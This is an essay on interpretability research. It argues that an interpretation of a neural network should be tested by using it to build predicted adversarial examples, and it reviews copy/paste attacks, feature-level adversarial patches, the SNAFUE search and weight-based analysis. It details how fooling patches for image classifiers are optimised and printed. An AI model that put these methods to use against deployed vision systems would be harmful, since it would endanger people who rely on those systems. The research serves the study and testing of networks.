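# Building adversarial examples as a test of whether a neural network has been understood

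## What the standard demands and why it was proposed

A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network gives good answers on example data. No programmer writes down how the network gets from an input to an answer, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand.

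That definition doesn't require the characterisation to be correct, and correctness is hard to check because there is usually no known right answer about what goes on inside a network. Some researchers have proposed testing an interpretation by using it to find the network's failures. People who know how a network works should be able to predict which inputs it will get wrong, and then make such inputs. Under the strict form of the standard, an interpretation gets no credit until someone has done this.

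### The basic terms

An interpretation is a falsifiable claim about what a part of a network represents or computes, such as "this neuron detects dogs." The claim that a neuron "has something to do with animals" barely qualifies, because almost no observation would count against it.

The part can be a neuron, a feature or a circuit. A neuron is a unit in one of the network's layers that takes in numbers from the layer before and outputs one number, its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a curved edge. Sometimes one neuron represents a feature, but often many neurons represent it jointly, and researchers then look for a pattern across all of them. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic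 of Inference*, give the example of a group of attention heads (components of a language model that move information from one word to another) that together identify the indirect object of a clause. They also advise treating the choice between neuron, feature and circuit as a hypothesis in its own right, because researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whichever level their method gave promising results.

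Evidence for an interpretation can come from ablation, which replaces a component's activity with a fixed or unrelated value to see what changes. It can also come from weight-based analysis, which identifies a mechanism from the network's parameters without running the network on data. Räuker and colleagues describe weight-based methods that group neurons into modules using only the graph of weights between them. These methods are attractive because their results don't depend on which inputs were collected.

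Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly treat it as how well an explanation fits a model, and they add that explanations in this field must be falsifiable. In practice, the word often means something considerably weaker. According to Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, researchers call a method faithful when interventions confirm that the features it identifies have a causal link to some behaviour. Much of the argument about testing interpretations comes from the gap between showing such a link and showing that an explanation closely matches the network.

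Definitions of "adversarial example" differ in a way that matters here. The change to the input does not have to be small, although the best-known cases are images with a change too small to see. In the standard example, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon after the image is altered by less than one brightness step of an ordinary image file. Such small changes are mostly unhelpful for testing interpretations, because it is hard to turn a claim about dogs or fur into a prediction about invisible speckle.

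*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines two kinds of adversarial example. Both definitions compare f(x), the network's answer to an image x, with o(x), the answer of an oracle, in practice a human. A perturbation-based adversarial example is an image x within a small distance ε of some test image x′, where the network gets x′ right, the oracle gives both images the same label, and f(x) ≠ o(x). An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic-looking image with f(x) ≠ o(x), whether or not it is close to a test image, so every perturbation-based example is also an unrestricted one. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest using this looser definition, partly because a defence against small pixel changes gives no protection from an attacker who slightly rotates the picture.

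The test suits the looser definition of an adversarial example as an input chosen to make the network's answer differ from the one a competent judge would give. Large, visible changes therefore count. *SCOOTER* (2025) lists a stricter condition among the properties that earlier work informally assigns to unrestricted adversarial examples: a person looking at the image alone does not notice any modification. That would rule out a copy/paste attack, in which someone pastes one natural image into another. The condition is sensible if the worry is an attacker slipping past a human reviewer, but it is unnecessary for testing whether a network has been understood.

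The judge is there to stop people from cheating by changing the correct answer. If someone pastes a huge dog over a photograph of a cat and the network answers "dog", the network has not failed, because the judge would now say "dog" too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* objects to defining adversarial examples by disagreement with humans, because that definition would make it impossible to create one for a human. The objection applies if the judge has to be human, but not if the judge only has to be competent. A competent judge could be a calculator when the task is sums, or a person with plenty of time when the subjects had only a glimpse of the image.

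### A guess reported as a finding

The standard was proposed in response to a complaint that researchers treat untested interpretations as findings. Räuker and colleagues write that interpretability techniques "generate hypotheses - not conclusions". Yet a researcher may run a tool on a neuron, see output that looks like a familiar thing, and publish a paper announcing a detector for that thing. Räuker and colleagues call this mistake pervasive, and point out that very plausible explanations often fail simple sanity checks or have counterexamples that are easy to find. Cherry-picking adds to the problem, because showing only the neurons that came out well makes methods that explain simple mechanisms nicely look better than they are.

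In 2023 Stephen Casper, a lead author on the survey and then a PhD student at MIT, did a small check of how common this fault was. He looked up the papers with "interpretability" in the title that were accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference. There were four, and he judged that none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. Four papers judged by one reader, who had already published the complaint, are thin evidence of a rate, but they at least show that the fault was getting past peer review at a leading venue.

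The same complaint appears in *Position* (2026), which reports small audits of papers that make causal claims about networks and finds that authors keep offering a validation score where the claim needs an argument. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies activity from one run of a network into another and measures how much the output changes. A measurable effect does not show that the network normally uses that route, since the effect can flow through dormant or parallel pathways. The paper explains the error clearly but disclaims any estimate of how common it is, since one person coded the first ten papers and the larger sample used only abstracts and metadata.

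An example from Lee and colleagues shows why more data of the same sort may not help. Suppose a model translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. In its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and some neuron determines whether the model writes the masculine article. That neuron could be detecting doctors or detecting men, and the two interpretations agree on every sentence like those in the training data. But choosing the masculine article because someone is a doctor is a bias, whereas choosing it because he is a man is correct grammar.

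We can separate the two interpretations by testing the model on an input where they disagree, such as a sentence that makes plain the doctor is a woman. If the neuron detects doctors, the translation should come out masculine, which a competent judge would mark wrong. If it detects men, the translation should be fine. The first interpretation therefore gives us a predicted failure, meaning an input or class of inputs that we name, based on the interpretation, as one the network will get wrong before anyone runs the network on it. I think the same reasoning applies to any pair of rival interpretations that the available data cannot tell apart, and that it is the best motivation for the standard.

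### The dog neuron

Casper's own argument, made in a 2023 series of blog posts, starts from usefulness. In his invented example, a researcher uses a visualisation tool to synthesise a picture that strongly activates one neuron in an image classifier. The picture looks like dogs, so the researcher announces that the tool works and has found a dog neuron. Casper considers this only a reasonable hypothesis.

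The researcher then passes some images through the network and finds, as predicted, that the neuron responds more consistently to dog pictures than to others. Casper still doesn't accept the conclusion, because the neuron might correlate with dogs while doing something much more complicated. Räuker and colleagues are a little less critical of this kind of check, calling it somewhat more rigorous and valuable, though not ideal.

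Some experimental evidence supports the refusal. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) examined the effects of ablating groups of units in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). Ablating neurons that respond selectively often had no effect, so a neuron can respond selectively to dogs, for example, and matter little to how the network classifies them. The neurons that a decoding method singled out were also only weakly related to those whose removal did damage. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better.

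In the last step, the researcher ablates the neuron. The network stops classifying dogs correctly, even in images unlike those it was trained on, but performs as before on everything else. This satisfies Casper because the researcher used the interpretation to make a specific change to the network, and the change had the intended effect.

Ablation is an advance, but it supports a weaker claim than "this is a dog neuron". Räuker and colleagues reason that if a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, removing it should hurt dog classification. But if removing a neuron hurts dog classification, it doesn't follow that the neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component computes), and an ablation establishes only causal relevance. It can mislead even about relevance,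 because later components sometimes compensate for a missing attention head, by amounts that vary from input to input.

Suppose the neuron really detects dog snouts, and the network relies on snouts to recognise dogs. Ablating the neuron would ruin dog classification and leave the rest intact, as in Casper's example. A picture with a dog's snout but no dog would reveal that the neuron detects snouts. Casper's example passes his test without including an adversarial example, which is a little odd for the founding example of a standard about them.

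### Why usefulness, and where attacks come in

Casper sorts the useful things people can do with an interpretation into three kinds:

- predicting or producing behaviour on new inputs, which covers designing adversarial examples and finding planted trojans
- controlling the system through edits guided by the interpretation
- replacing the system, or part of it, with something simpler, such as a decision tree or a short program

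He holds that these are the only options, since one can work with the inputs, work with the system, or get rid of it. Ablating the dog neuron counts as control, while building an attack is one of several tasks under new inputs. The 2022 survey had already used nearly the same grouping when it listed designing novel adversaries, manual editing and reverse engineering as examples of evaluation by useful work.

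Casper gave several reasons for making usefulness the measure in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. He argued that if powerful AI might arrive soon, more people should be working on applications. He also thought that the part of the field concerned with AI safety leans too far towards basic understanding and needs more applied work to balance it. Finally, he said that applied work gives a clearer signal of whether the field is making progress. The first two reasons concern what researchers should work on, and only the third bears on whether a given interpretation is true.

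Filan objected that a science of what happens inside networks could be valuable without immediate application. Casper agreed and said he wanted a mix. This matters when someone uses the standard to criticize a paper, because an interpretation with no application yet has not been shown to be useful but may still be correct.

Another argument for using new inputs does not depend on an engineer's priorities. As Räuker and colleagues note, any method that relies on a dataset can only characterise behaviour on that dataset's distribution, and a test validates an interpretation only for the kind of data it used. Failures that matter in deployment are likely to be ones that nobody put in the test set, so an interpretation that can identify them adds to what ordinary evaluation provides.

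### Necessary, sufficient, or some evidence

People who invoke the standard often conflate three claims of different strength. One is that researchers must build a failure before they can be credited with understanding the network. Another is that building one is enough to show understanding. The weakest is that a constructed failure is evidence for the interpretation, and how strong that evidence is depends on the case.

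Little in the cited work supports the claim that passing this test is necessary for understanding a network. Casper says that, from an engineer's perspective, it is not yet meaningful to call something a dog neuron until one has done something useful with the interpretation. That makes some useful task necessary, but he accepts an ablation. Räuker and colleagues write that interpretability techniques can be evaluated only so far as they help users make testable predictions, which makes prediction necessary but doesn't specify what must be predicted. Lee and colleagues come closest. They require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and by "predictive" they have in mind anticipating failures. But they set this requirement for interpretability that is to serve as a form of evaluation. Strict necessity would also be awkward, because people could never get credit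 for understanding a network that had no failures to find, however well they understood it.

Casper leans towards sufficiency in the interview, where he says that you have understood a network very well if you can understand it enough to exploit it. Read closely, this is about exploiting a network by means of understanding it, and so it assumes the connection that a test would have to establish. Attacks do not need that connection. Brown and colleagues list simple guess-and-check among the ways to find adversarial examples. Filan's example in the same conversation was a program trained to beat the best Go-playing systems, whose strategy human players could then study and copy. Whatever people understood about the victim, they understood it after the attack existed. (Casper does think that an attack is itself a bit like an interpretation, though perhaps not a rich or mechanistic one.)

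Most of the careful statements support the evidence version. The survey calls designing adversaries "a way" to demonstrate a tool's usefulness rigorously. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by more than two dozen researchers, repeats the warning against treating hypotheses as conclusions. It ties understanding to predicting a network's behaviour or meeting practical goals with it, and lists predicting failures and adversarial examples as one of six forms of validation. It also asks for comparison with competitive baselines. Casper co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is less broad than it looks.

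The evidence version has the further advantage that one can say what the strength depends on. Let H be the interpretation and E the event that an input named from H fools the network. By Bayes' rule, observing E multiplies the odds of H by

P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Suppose the snout interpretation, if correct, makes it 90% likely that a certain picture will fool the classifier. (The figures here are invented.) If pictures of that general sort would fool it 60% of the time even if the interpretation were wrong, a successful attack multiplies the odds that the interpretation is correct by only 1.5. If they would fool it 3% of the time, success multiplies the odds by 30. The attack looks equally impressive in both cases, so looking at it doesn't reveal how strong the evidence is. Necessity and sufficiency are the extreme cases. A failure by the classifier would be necessary if a correct interpretation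 always produced one, so that its absence refuted the interpretation, and sufficient if a wrong interpretation never did.

### The test, step by step

Under the evidence version of the standard, testing an interpretation takes five steps. Their order matters because each step limits what the next can show. The example here is the snout neuron.

1. State the claim. Name the part of the network, what it represents or computes, and the inputs for which this is supposed to hold: "this neuron detects dog snouts, and on ordinary photographs the network answers 'dog' mainly because of it." It helps to write down the nearest rival as well, here that the neuron combines snout, ears and fur. Where the claim came from makes no difference at this stage.

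2. Predict a failure, before running the network on it. The snout claim implies that a photograph of a cat with a small dog's snout pasted beside it will come out as "dog". The rival implies that it mostly won't. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) has a scoring scale for validation plans that fits here, though its authors made it for experiments proposed by AI agents. A plan gets full marks if it targets the hypothesis's key prediction and cleanly separates the hypothesis from nearby alternatives. It gets half marks if it tests the claim only indirectly or bundles several claims together, and none if, for instance, the expected result would actually refute the hypothesis.

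3. Build the failure. Make the pictures, have competent judges label them without seeing the network's answers, then run the network. Report every picture tried. Ten successes out of twelve and ten out of four thousand are different results, and a figure showing the best ten looks the same for both.

4. Compare with a baseline attack, meaning one built without the interpretation. Someone who has never heard of the snout claim could paste in ears, paws or random cut-outs of the same size, or let an optimiser search for a patch, with the same number of attempts. The rate at which simple cut-outs succeed is a rough estimate of the denominator above. The optimiser answers a more practical question, whether the interpretation was worth having for someone who only wanted to break the network.

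5. Decide what the result supports. If snouts work far better than the other cut-outs, the snout claim gains on its rival, for photographs like those in the test. If everything works about equally well, the experimenter has learned that the classifier is fragile and very little about the neuron. If snouts fail, then either the claim is wrong or something else in the network outvotes the neuron on these pictures, and it takes a look at the neuron's activation to tell which.

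## Building failures from visual features

The cat with a dog's snout pasted beside it was an invented example, but researchers have built copy/paste attacks like it since at least 2019. The attacker only chooses what to paste and where, without optimising the pixels, so whatever fools the network must be something that ordinary photographs contain.

A researcher starts with an association they have found in the network between a visual feature and a class, such as stripes counting towards "zebra". They look for an object that has the feature but doesn't belong to the class, such as a striped deckchair, and paste a photograph of it into pictures of horses. They then compare the network's outputs before and after the change. The class of the original pictures ("horse") is the source class, and the class the association predicts ("zebra") is the target class.

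Naming the target class beforehand makes the test stricter. Anything that covers part of a horse, including a deckchair, may lower a classifier's confidence in "horse", and because the confidences sum to 1, confidence in other classes then rises. A rise in "zebra" supports the association, because obstruction alone gives no reason to expect that class over any other.

### Maps, formulas and captions

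The methods differ mainly in how they find the association. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the activations of one layer of InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which span 1,000 classes. They passed a million photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one randomly chosen position in each. They used a layout algorithm to place similar activations close together on a plane, then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations within each cell, and synthesised a picture that would produce that average. They also estimated which class each cell supports most, based on how fast each class's score rises as the activations rise.

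The atlas lets people compare the features that support two classes. In one middle layer, windows, cranes and water all support "fireboat", but windows taken alone support "streetcar" even more strongly. Using the atlas, Carter and colleagues found that a picture of a baseball can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Someone studying whales would be unlikely to think of a baseball. But an atlas only suggests attacks, because the class label on a cell is an average over all the settings in which its features occurred, and a feature may count differently in the picture that someone wants to attack. The atlas also omits features missing from the sampled photographs.

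Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas instead of pictures. Their main vision network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. They used a set of images in which every pixel carries human labels like "water" or "blue". For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, they marked the positions where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5%. They then searched for a combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that picks out the same positions. The score is intersection over union:

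IoU = (positions in both sets) / (positions in either set)

A perfect description scores 1. The average score over neurons was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, a 68% improvement. Even the longer formulas are rough descriptions, since on average a neuron and its formula overlap on about a tenth of the area that either one covers.

These neurons feed directly into the class scores, so a single weight gives each neuron's contribution to each class. One of the main contributors to "clean room" is a neuron that also detects ice and igloos. Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". When they varied the igloo's size and position, the attack was quite reliable unless the igloo was too small. Pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" worked less consistently.

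Mu and Andreas also tried the pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes. The igloo attack did not work on them. Another attack used a neuron that contributes to "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Recolouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks. Mu and Andreas took this shared failure as a sign of biases in the training data, and the igloo failure as a quirk of one network. The igloo failure is better evidence for testing a claim about a particular neuron, because the blue-water failure also occurs in networks that don't contain the neuron being tested.

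The same method works on sentences, with inserted words in place of pasted pictures. Mu and Andreas analysed a network that takes a premise and a hypothesis and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). One neuron fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody". Its weight is +0.047 towards contradiction, −0.117 towards entailment and −0.053 towards neutral. Given the premise that three women prepare a meal in a kitchen, the network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as entailed. Mu and Andreas then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." The right answer is now neutral, since the premise leaves open whether anyone else is cooking, but the network classified it as a contradiction, as one would expect from the weights. However, "nobody" was already known to be one of the words most strongly associated with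 contradiction in this training set, so someone who had only counted words could have planned the same attack.

Formulas can only use labels that somebody put in the dataset. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced them with free text. Their system, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description d that maximises

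log p(d | E) − log p(d)

where E is the set of marked regions. The first term is high if a person would describe those regions with d. The second penalises phrases that people would use for any neuron, so "splashes of water" can beat "things". (In practice the system gives the penalty a weight of 0.2, because the full penalty makes the descriptions disfluent.) Both probabilities come from models trained on about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons, and *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such descriptions, points out that this dependence on a curated dataset limits MILAN on tasks beyond it.

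Some neurons respond to things that have little in common, such as dog faces and cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that neurons like these make a network easy to fool, and tested one whose description, generated by MILAN, mentioned animals and vehicles. The neuron had strong connections to the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They took three photographs containing neither animals nor vehicles and pasted in objects from the neuron's description. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network classified the image as "amphibian", which they present as an animal class unrelated to the pasted object.

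In ImageNet's list of classes, however, "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle. Labeling a picture containing a military vehicle "amphibian" is therefore a fairly small mistake, and it doesn't show that the network has confused vehicles with animals. The neuron may still respond to both, but this picture isn't evidence of it. An attacker who writes down the predicted failure also needs to check what the target label means.

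All of these attacks are demonstrations. Hernandez and colleagues built theirs for single photographs, not a whole source class, and neither they nor Mu and Andreas report how many pasted objects failed. An attacker who starts from a neuron can learn which classes it supports and attack those, but has no direct way to find what would make the network mistake a bee for a fly.

### Feature-level adversaries

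In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) chose the mistake they wanted the network to make, then used an optimiser to search for features that cause it. An optimiser that can change pixels freely usually produces speckle that nobody can describe, so they had it make its changes through an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture.

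The generator was BigGAN, which builds a picture through a series of layers. The numbers inside those layers are its internal representation of the picture. Changing the numbers in a layer, instead of individual pixels, changes what the generator draws, so the result tends to contain recognisable shapes and markings. An adversarial change made this way is called a feature-level adversary.

The optimiser looks for a change δ to the numbers in one layer that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

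E over x, t, l of [ L_xent( C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y ) + L_reg( A(x, δ, t, l) ) ]

A is the altered image and C is the classifier under attack. L_xent, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target class y. It is 4.6 when that confidence is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. L_reg penalises images with unwanted properties.

E stands for an average over source images x, transformations t and insertion positions l, none of which the optimiser controls. For patches, the transformations included blurring, noise, rotation and changes of colour and perspective. A patch that fools the classifier across many photographs, positions and distortions is treated as information about the network because it has to use something the classifier responds to more generally, whereas a change that works on one photograph may depend on an accident of that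 photograph.

A patch that makes a bee look like a fly would be uninformative if it simply showed a fly. Casper and colleagues call a patch "disguised" if a person can easily say what it shows and it doesn't resemble the target class. They encouraged this through the penalty:

L_reg(a) = λ₁ TV(a) + λ₂ L_logistic(D(P(a))) + λ₃ H(C′(P(a))) − λ₄ L_xent(C′(P(a)), y)

P(a) is the adversarial feature, cut out of the image and resized, and the λs set how much each term counts. The terms work as follows:

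- TV, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. All the attacks used it.
- D is BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. Its term penalises patches that look fake.
- H is the entropy of the confidences that a second classifier C′ assigns. It is low when C′ settles on one class, so this term makes the patch look like some definite thing.
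- The last term has a minus sign, so it rewards patches that C′ does not classify as the target.

The optimiser produces the disguise without anyone specifying what it should be. The disguises were imperfect. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane (the bird), but with some of a pufferfish's colours and patterning. Casper and colleagues suggest that the crane-like details may fade when the patch is shrunk to fit into another picture, leaving the pufferfish-like ones.

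The attacks targeted a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and put the feature into the picture in three ways. In a patch attack, the generator draws a square that is pasted over one sixteenth of a photograph. A region attack replaces a block of the numbers in a generator layer while the generator is drawing a whole picture, so the new feature blends into its surroundings. This works only on generated pictures. A generalized-patch attack starts from a region attack, finds the tenth of the pixels that changed most after some smoothing, and cuts out that shape to paste anywhere. Region and generalized-patch attacks could alter an eighth of the image. Patch attacks were generally the most successful.

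To find out which parts of the method mattered, Casper and colleagues compared the full patch attack with six versions that left out the generator or some of the disguise terms. Without the generator or any disguise terms, the method is the same as the pixel-level adversarial patch that other researchers introduced in 2017. For each version, they generated attacks on random target classes until they had 250 in which the ResNet50 did not classify the patch alone as the target. They then measured the network's confidence in the target class over 100 source images per attack. The pixel-level patches were the least effective. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the generator, because excluding patches that were classified as the target on their own may have removed the strongest pixel-level ones. A patch that produces "fly" when pasted into a picture is also likely to produce "fly" by itself.

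They also ran a baseline with no optimiser. Photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch and pasted in, gave a mean target confidence of 0.0024. Patches cut from the centre of such photographs gave 0.0018. Spreading confidence evenly over ImageNet's thousand classes would give each 0.001, so pasting in a small picture of the target object had almost no effect. The adversarial patches therefore can't work by looking roughly like the target. They contain something that raises this network's confidence in the target class much more than a picture of the object does.

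The patches also kept some of their effect when printed. Casper and colleagues made 100 more, chose the ten with the highest mean target confidence, printed them and photographed each next to nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of jeans. The mean target confidence over the 90 photographs was 0.312, more than half of what the same patches had achieved digitally. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.318, and the photographs are not independent because the same patches and objects recur. *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an example of a successful attack. The network classified a pair of jeans as "jean" with confidence 0.977 and the patch as "great grey owl" with confidence 0.808. With the printed patch beside the jeans, it gave 0.930 to "loggerhead", a sea turtle.

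### The bee and the traffic light

A picture of an owl generated by an optimiser can make a network classify jeans as a turtle, but a photograph of an owl would not necessarily do the same. A person may describe what they see in a feature-level patch and still be wrong about why it works.

Casper and colleagues ask whether their own adversaries work because of their interpretable qualities or because of "hidden motifs". They trained patches to make a network classify pictures of bees as flies, and the patches showed coloured circles. This suggests that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. But the circles might be incidental. Optimisation could have produced another pattern in the patch, too subtle for a person to notice, that fools the network.

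A photograph of a traffic light has coloured circles but nothing else that the optimiser drew, so it can help show whether the circles or hidden motifs make the patch work. If the circles are responsible, the photograph should work about as well as the patch, whereas if hidden motifs are responsible, it should have no particular effect on the "fly" classification. Pasting a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the network's classification from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

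This is good evidence that something in an ordinary photograph of a traffic light can do what the patch did, and a person found that object by looking at the patch. It doesn't show which property of the traffic light matters. Separating the effects of its coloured discs, dark casing and straight edges would require testing other objects, such as coloured buttons without a casing or a grey disc in a black box. This picture's classification may also have been easy to change, because the network was only 55% confident in the bee and a fly is one of the classes most like a bee.

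A further result suggests that the association depends on the combination. Casper and colleagues tried a simpler way of getting ideas, inspired by the activation atlas. They synthesised pictures that maximise the network's output for "fly" and for "bee", then looked for differences. They found little sign of traffic lights in the "fly" pictures. Similarly, they had inferred from their adversaries that adding a blue object would make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the synthesised African elephants showed no more blue than the Indian ones. Their explanation is that the synthesised pictures show what is typical of a class, whereas the adversaries show what has to be added to a particular source class. They judged the pictures by eye, knowing what to look for, so this comparison is weaker than a measured one.

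Some associations that such patches reveal do not lead to failures. Patches aimed at "barbershop" showed the stripes of a barber's pole, a sensible feature for a network to use. Patches aimed at "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which is a harmful association even if no one builds an attack from it.

Casper and colleagues are fairly open about how they selected their copy/paste examples. They made the adversaries for these examples without the disguise terms and looked through them by hand for patterns that resembled natural objects. With one exception, they limited themselves to ten natural patches per attack. They then inserted the chosen patch into 50 images of the source class and showed the six in which confidence in the target rose most. The average confidences printed with those pictures cover only the same six images. Choosing the best cases makes the evidence look stronger,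 so these averages show how well the attack can work, but estimating how often it works also requires the results for the other 44 images.

The exception was an attempt to turn traffic lights into flies, where the features the optimiser drew differed from those in the bee patches. The paper doesn't claim that the resulting pictures are adversarial, and later work by some of the same researchers calls this attack unsuccessful. They call their evaluation a proof of concept.

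### SNAFUE

A person had to look at the patches, think of traffic lights and find a picture of one. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated that step with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding here is the list of activations an image produces in the network's penultimate layer. The idea is that a photograph with the same embedding as a successful adversarial patch should have a similar effect on the class scores, even if nobody can explain why.

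For each pair of source and target classes, the search works as follows:

1. Train 30 feature-level patches that make source images come out as the target, and keep the ten most effective.
2. Pass these ten through the network and record their embeddings. Do the same for a pool of roughly a quarter of a million natural images, which need no labels. The pool's embeddings can serve for every later attack.
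3. Adjust the patches' embeddings. Activations that vary widely across the ten patches count for less, or for nothing, since they are unlikely to be what the patches have in common. More successful patches count for more.
4. Compare each natural image with each patch by cosine similarity, which measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction. Keep the 300 natural images most similar to any patch, leaving out those for which the network already ranks the target among its ten likeliest classes.
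5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 source images, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

Step 4's filter keeps a search for objects that make a bee look like a fly from returning photographs of flies. Without the embeddings, the search would have to paste every image in the pool into source images to find out which ones work. Most of the computing time goes into training the synthetic patches, but Casper and colleagues found that anywhere from 4 to 64 of them gave comparable results, which they attribute to redundancy among the patches. This redundancy reduces the computing time needed, but it also means the search may miss other weaknesses between the same two classes.

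They first tried to reproduce earlier attacks on a ResNet18. They knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, three each from the activation atlas, the natural-language descriptions and the feature-level adversaries. SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine. Most of these resembled the objects that people had chosen, and some showed features that the earlier work had missed. These results slightly support the earlier interpretations, because the search arrived at similar features without being told to look for objects such as traffic lights or baseballs.

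In two larger experiments, Casper and colleagues counted results over many pairs of source and target classes. In one, every ImageNet class was a source, and its targets were the five classes the network most often confused it with. In the other, the sources were ten kinds of clothing and the targets were ten traffic-related classes. They chose these because clothing often appears with people, and a car's vision system that misses pedestrians is dangerous. A patch "works on an image" if the network classifies the image as the target class after the patch is added.

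| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Class pairs attacked | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches selected | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked on at least half of the source images | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked on at least one image | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row is weak evidence, because each pair had ten selected patches and 50 source images, and one success among those 500 combinations was enough. In the first experiment, the pairs were also classes that the network already confuses. The row above is more informative and shows that the method depends strongly on the classes being related. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half the images even between clothing and traffic, so the network can make those mistakes. Either the pool contained no natural object that reliably induces them, or SNAFUE failed to find it.

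For the similar classes, Casper and colleagues also cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them as heavily as SNAFUE's. Of these patches, 10.4% worked on at least half of the images, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's. Pasting in a piece of the actual target is thus still the easier way to get the target as an answer, though it isn't much of an attack. The 10.4% looks surprisingly high next to the near-zero confidences for target photographs in the earlier study, but here the classes were similar, the patches covered about 15% of the picture instead of 6%, and screening had removed the weak ones.

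Screening also affects SNAFUE's own figures, since the more natural images it screened, the better its final ten performed. SNAFUE chose the winners using 50 source images, which are all the validation images that ImageNet has for a class. The reported success rates also come from 50 source images, so they might well be lower on new photographs of the same classes. However, the totals cover every class pair in each experiment, including the failures, so readers can see how often the method works.

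In some of the successful examples, cats make the network classify envelopes as cartons and photocopiers as printers. Young children make it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle, probably because children appear in the training photographs of tricycles. Other associations are harder to attribute to the training data, such as black and white birds with killer whales, or red and orange cars with fiddler crabs.

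Others are not really failures of the network. To turn a hippopotamus into an Indian elephant, SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants. These passed the filter, which removes images of the target class only when the network ranks that class highly. A competent judge might accept "Indian elephant" for a picture with a small elephant in it, or at least consider it a much smaller mistake. No human judge labelled the pictures behind the totals, so an unknown share of the 3,451 would not count as adversarial examples in the sense used here.

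SNAFUE also leaves interpretation until last. It returns ten photographs, and someone has to work out what they have in common, so it is debatable how much understanding the search itself provides. Sometimes the common feature is unclear. For an attack that makes the network mistake one breed of brown dog for another, several of the images contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these might have mattered. Casper and colleagues also tried to automate this step by captioning each image with one model and asking ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries identified the cats and the children, but the one for the black and white birds was "Images of birds in various settings and poses", which omits the colouring that apparently connects them to killer whales.

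## Building failures directly from weights

The attacks built from visual features all start with pictures, so they miss any weakness those pictures don't reveal. Weight-based analysis starts from the network's parameters instead. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used it to attack a small classifier of handwritten digits. They constructed the attack without any training and without running the network on any images.

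A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a basic network block in which each unit computes a weighted sum of all its inputs. The unit then normally applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear step such as replacing negative sums with zero. This step makes the weights hard to interpret, because a weight has no effect while its unit outputs zero, and whether that happens depends on the whole input. Pearce and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing networks without this step.

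### A layer that only multiplies

A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each unit and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here x is the input (a list of numbers), W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Many current language models contain gated linear units, which do the same thing but apply an activation function to one of the two sums.

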